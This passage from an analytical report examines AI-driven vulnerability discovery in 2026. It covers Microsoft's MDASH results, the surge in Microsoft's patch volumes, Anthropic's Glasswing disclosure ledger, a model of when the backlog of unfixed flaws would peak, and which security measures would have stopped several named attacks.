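| CyberGym in June, counting any crash | 96.5% |

Microsoft uses the private driver in job interviews and has never published it, so the models can't have seen the answers in training. They may have seen public descriptions of the old Windows flaws, though not the code. The two sets of old flaws are small, so finding seven out of seven is consistent with a true rate as low as about 60%, and finding 27 out of 28 with a rate as low as about 82%. Microsoft writes that these tests don't predict how many future flaws MDASH will find.

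CyberGym is easier than real work because, in the setting Microsoft used, MDASH gets a description of the flaw it is supposed to find. The June score also counts crashes caused by other flaws.

Real discoveries are better evidence. Microsoft credited MDASH with finding 16 new vulnerabilities in May, four of them critical, although Microsoft had already patched at least two of them in April. It credited MDASH with ten more in June, including several that could let an attacker run code remotely. Those ten were about 5% of the 206 vulnerabilities Microsoft patched that month, so MDASH was useful but had not yet replaced other ways of finding flaws.

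MDASH failed on 52 of the CyberGym tasks in June. In 34 of those, it reached the last stage but couldn't produce a working demonstration. Attackers have to get past this stage too, and they usually need an input that does more than crash the program. But defenders can fix a flaw they can't demonstrate if the explanation convinces an engineer.

### 1,400 fixes in a month

Microsoft's monthly patches grew much larger after the summer. In *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, Krebs (2026) reports that Microsoft attributes the volume of discoveries to large language models.

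| Month | Vulnerabilities Microsoft fixed |
|---|---|
| Typical month in 2025 | about 100 |
| June 2026 | 206 |
| September 2026 | nearly 1,000 |
| October 2026 | more than 1,400 |
| November 2026 | 1,093 |

October's total was higher than any earlier full year's. Otto (2026), in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*, says the same of November, but that conflicts with the figure of 1,261 that Krebs (2026) quotes for 2020 in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*. Krebs also reports that Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 fixes in 2026 by 10 November.

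This is the largest measured gain for defenders. Microsoft knew of only one flaw in each of the October and November batches that attackers were already exploiting, so it fixed nearly all of them before any known attack. But most would probably never have been exploited. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra pointed out in October that CISA had added only 26 Microsoft vulnerabilities to its catalogue of exploited flaws that year, equal to well under 1% of the more than 4,000 Microsoft had fixed by then. If AI finds flaws that attackers would have ignored, the number of fixes can grow much faster than the protection they provide.

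A fix protects a computer only after the customer installs it, which often requires a restart. Companies also test updates first, in case a change breaks other software, and Krebs reports that the huge batches are straining the teams who do this. Microsoft combines most Windows fixes into one monthly update, so Windows users do not have to install 1,400 separate patches, but an update that changes more code gives a cautious company more to test.

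A patch can leave customers worse off until they install it, because releasing it also discloses the flaw it fixes. On the day of release, Microsoft's count of fixes rises along with the number of publicly known flaws on every machine that hasn't been updated.

Flaws in open-source software take more steps to fix. Suppose a free image library used by the kitchen firm's upload page has a flaw. The library's maintainer, who looks after its code, has to release a fixed version. The company that makes the upload page then has to include that version in its product, and the contractor has to install the update. The maintainer can mark the flaw as fixed weeks before the firm is safe. Organisations typically take three months to patch even flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine about research by the credit-rating company Moody's.

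### Anthropic's ledger

Outsiders can follow part of this process for Project Glasswing because Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws it has found in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports how VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity sorted the entries dated 2 November.

| Entries in the ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
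| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Total | 7,349 |

The ledger covers less than a fifth of the 37,966 findings Anthropic claims. About 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers were marked fixed.

That percentage understates the share of flaws that have been fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked Garrity's count against Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws with a published fix. That total includes fixes from projects that released a patch without replying to Anthropic's report, and it raises the share to about 12%. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. Garrity's records also suggest that 217 is too low, since he had found 442 published CVEs credited to Anthropic.

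The trend looks worse than the total. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity shows that Anthropic added 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked fixed rose by 15. The number reported but not marked fixed more than doubled in eight weeks, from 2,096 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Slow record-keeping probably explains some of this, because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches. Many of the reports were also new, so maintainers had had little time to respond.

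Checking whether candidate flaws are real takes a lot of the time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports 29,000 candidate flaws, of which its reviewers had checked about 6,000. Anthropic calls human checking its bottleneck. In October it began letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, and it sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. This shifts some of the checking to maintainers but doesn't remove the bottleneck.

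Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor ones and nine still awaited assessment. Anthropic claims that a much higher share of its findings, 94.2%, are real, but Cornelißen explains that this figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked. It also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Experts have examined curl's code unusually closely, so it probably has fewer real flaws left to find, which would raise the share of false alarms.

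Cornelißen runs a much smaller search that checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He has a stake in the comparison, but the results suggest that maintainers can keep up when they get fewer, well-supported reports.

Garrity points out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs, which he takes as evidence against Anthropic's warnings. At the usual rate of about 1.4%, there would have been about six. But the number would also be low if maintainers had repaired the flaws before attackers could use them, and it's impossible to tell from the count alone whether that happened or attackers just didn't want the flaws.

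Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) will soon cut the time maintainers have before Anthropic publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) attributes the change to AI, which makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Keeping a flaw secret protects users less if an attacker may soon find it anyway. But where a maintainer can't meet the new deadline, publication will reveal the flaw to attackers who would not have found it.

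### When the backlog would peak

A simple model can test Microsoft's forecast of a rise followed by a fall. Suppose the world's software contains 10,000 undiscovered flaws and nobody adds new ones. Each month, people find 5% of the flaws that are still undiscovered, which is 500 in the first month, and maintainers repair 200. The backlog is the number of flaws found but not repaired.

The backlog grows by 300 flaws in the first month. Finders then have fewer flaws left to discover, so their monthly total shrinks. They find 209 in month 18 and 199 in month 19, when the total first drops below the 200 that maintainers can repair each month. The backlog therefore peaks at about 2,430 flaws after 18 months, and maintainers clear it in month 46.

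The time to the peak, in months, is roughly (S ÷ F) × ln(F ÷ R), where S is the stock of old flaws, F is the number found in the first month, R is the number repaired each month and ln is the natural logarithm. Here S is 10,000, F is 500 and R is 200, so the time to the peak is 20 × 0.92, or about 18 months.

| Change to the example | Peak after | Backlog at the peak | Cleared in |
|---|---|---|---|
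| None | 18 months | 2,430 | month 46 |
| 20,000 old flaws, still 500 found in the first month | 37 months | 4,760 | month 90 |
| Finders twice as fast, at 10% a month | 16 months | 4,950 | month 50 |
| Maintainers twice as fast, at 400 a month | 5 months | 260 | month 11 |
| Programmers add 100 new flaws a month | 28 months | 3,300 | month 79 |
| Programmers add 250 new flaws a month | never | no limit | never |

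Faster discovery makes the backlog peak slightly sooner and twice as high. Doubling the speed of repair cuts the peak by almost nine tenths, so the quality of AI-written patches is especially important. If models can write patches that maintainers trust, the backlog may stay small. If the patches resemble those Mierczuk and colleagues tested, they could add new flaws while appearing to remove old ones.

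For given rates of finding and repair, the timing of the peak depends on the size of the stock, which is the one number nobody can look up. Anthropic made an average of about 740 reports a month from April to the start of November, and maintainers published roughly 90 fixes a month. At those rates, every 10,000 flaws in the stock would delay the peak by about 28 months. That matches Microsoft's "multi-year period" if the stock is in the tens of thousands, but the estimate is very rough because Anthropic's pace of reporting depends on how many findings people can check.

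Duplicate reports can help estimate how many flaws exist. If two teams search the same program independently and each finds 100 flaws, an overlap of 50 suggests about 200 in total, while an overlap of five suggests 2,000. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November, an increase equal to over a third of the entries added. Garrity counts this against the project, but it could be good news if it means that few flaws are left to find. The evidence is weak because some duplicates may be a single scanner reporting the same flaw twice, and similar models tend to notice the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

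The backlog may also grow without anyone writing new code, because a better model can find flaws that earlier ones could not. When Microsoft tried newer models on the 52 tasks that MDASH had failed, the best combination solved 23. A new generation of models could therefore make the backlog grow again just as it starts to shrink.

The model also leaves out the installation of fixes. The kitchen firm's risk depends on how many flaws remain on its own server, and that number could keep rising even after maintainers worldwide had caught up on writing fixes.

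Microsoft's prediction of an eventual fall will thus come true only if programmers fix flaws faster than new ones appear. AI could help by catching mistakes before code is released, and Microsoft says its engineers now routinely use MDASH to do this. But programmers also use AI to write much more code than before, and nobody yet knows which effect will be larger.

### Which advice would have stopped which attack

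Microsoft's advice is mostly familiar. In its list of takeaways, it calls phishing-resistant sign-in, tightly limited administrator access and good account management the best safeguards. It also recommends faster patching and automated responses to intrusions. Geller (2026), in *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*, reports that AI is straining systems that organisations have long overlooked.

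| Attack | Measure | Step it would have blocked | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADEPUFFER | faster patching | entry through Langflow | the database server, if the attacker already had its password |
| Tycoon2FA | phishing-resistant sign-in | passing the victim's password and code to the real site | tricks that get a user to run a program or send money |
| Storm-3168 | fewer standing privileges | deleting the storage accounts | entry and reconnaissance |
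| s1ngularity | fewer standing privileges | using stolen tokens to publish private code | the AI search of developers' computers |
| ConnectWise compromise | automated response | further use of the stolen backup credentials | whatever the intruders copied before the alarm |

Of these attacks, JADEPUFFER would have been the easiest to stop with faster patching, since the Langflow patch was more than a year old. Faster patching would not have helped Storm-3168's victim, because the intruder signed in with valid credentials. In the s1ngularity case, the malware arrived as a new version of a trusted package, so a company that installed every update immediately was more exposed than one that waited a day. Fast patching also doesn't stop zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws before a patch exists.

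A company can't install every patch at once, so it has to choose which to install first. Chris Goettl of Ivanti, which sells patching software, told Krebs that CISA had listed 217 exploited vulnerabilities in 2026, out of some 95,000 CVEs. (Anthropic's ledger also has 217 fixes, but this is a coincidence.) About 44% of the vulnerabilities CISA listed were in devices at the edge of a network or in tools for managing computers remotely. Patching the listed vulnerabilities first seems sensible, but a company that patched only those would miss many of the ones on VulnCheck's longer list.

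Phishing-resistant sign-in works because a passkey can be used only on the website it was created for. If a user opens a fake page at another address, the attacker can't get anything from the passkey to sign in with, however convincing the email was. Phishing-resistant sign-in is therefore one of the few defences that AI-written messages do not weaken. It can't protect service principals, the identities that software uses to sign in without a person.

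For service principals, limiting privileges matters most. An identity that could read Azure storage but not delete it would have been far less useful to Storm-3168's operator. But some permissions are hard to remove. ConnectWise's customers, for example, could not have kept the backup service without giving it access to their mail.

The Azure attack also shows that automated responses depend on timing. The intruder explored the system for nearly 16 hours before the destruction began, and suspending the account during that time could have prevented all the damage. A system that waited for the first deletion would have had about seven minutes before most of the storage accounts were gone, too little time for a person to wake up and log in. Acting early risks suspending a program that is doing unusual but legitimate work. Simple automatic limits can be worth that risk. In Storm-0940's campaign,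 nearly 98% of the attempts hit locked accounts.

Microsoft's red team writes that most of what it exploits in account management has nothing to do with AI. This fits the table, in which every measure would have made sense ten years ago. The remark helps companies decide what to fix first, but it is poor evidence that AI changes little, because it describes the weaknesses and not the tools attackers use. An account with too much access is as useful to a person as to an agent, but an agent can check thousands of accounts to find one. Red teams also choose the easiest route in, so their experience shows little about what attackers would do after companies had closed it.

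### A seller's judgement, and other people's

Microsoft sells many of the products it recommends. Coker reports the company's view that defenders must invest in AI-based defences to match attackers' speed. At its Build conference in June, Microsoft (2026) promoted MDASH with a testimonial from the consultancy Accenture, and the post about the two clocks ends by inviting customers to join a preview.

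Either answer could serve Microsoft's commercial interest. A warning that attackers are ahead gives customers a reason to buy protection, and so does a claim that Microsoft's new system has put defenders ahead. Microsoft made both within four months. But some of its advice costs customers little, such as deleting unused permissions. Its commercial interest is probably a better reason to doubt the emphasis on AI products than to doubt the attacks, several of which other companies investigated independently.

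Government agencies support parts of Microsoft's argument. CISA's three-day deadline for the most urgent patches reflects the same concern about speed. Britain's cybersecurity centre saw AI-assisted attacks rise in the autumn, and the AI Security Institute found that the newest models could take over a hardened test network. None of this evidence measures what defenders gained over the same months, so it can't settle which side gained more. The headline of Martin's article on AI models that reached real systems during tests goes further than Microsoft, claiming that AI is set to help attackers "much more than defenders".

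The argument that AI favors defenders assumes that old flaws will eventually run out. Attackers need unrepaired flaws, and a software maker with the source code and a strong model can find and fix them first. Microsoft's June post comes closest to this view, and even the company's October forecast has the backlog falling eventually. The argument is strongest for a company like Microsoft, which can search its own code and update its own cloud, and weakest for a hospital running a ten-year-old device whose maker no longer issues patches.

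Garrity doubts the larger claims on both sides. He considers AI a valuable tool for finding vulnerabilities, but sees little sign that the flaws Anthropic found are as dangerous, or as close to being fixed, as its launch suggested. His company, VulnCheck, sells data about vulnerabilities, as Cornelißen notes, and would lose some of its appeal if AI companies could find and fix most flaws themselves. His doubts about the danger are harder to explain by this commercial interest, since more frightening vulnerabilities would presumably bring VulnCheck more customers.
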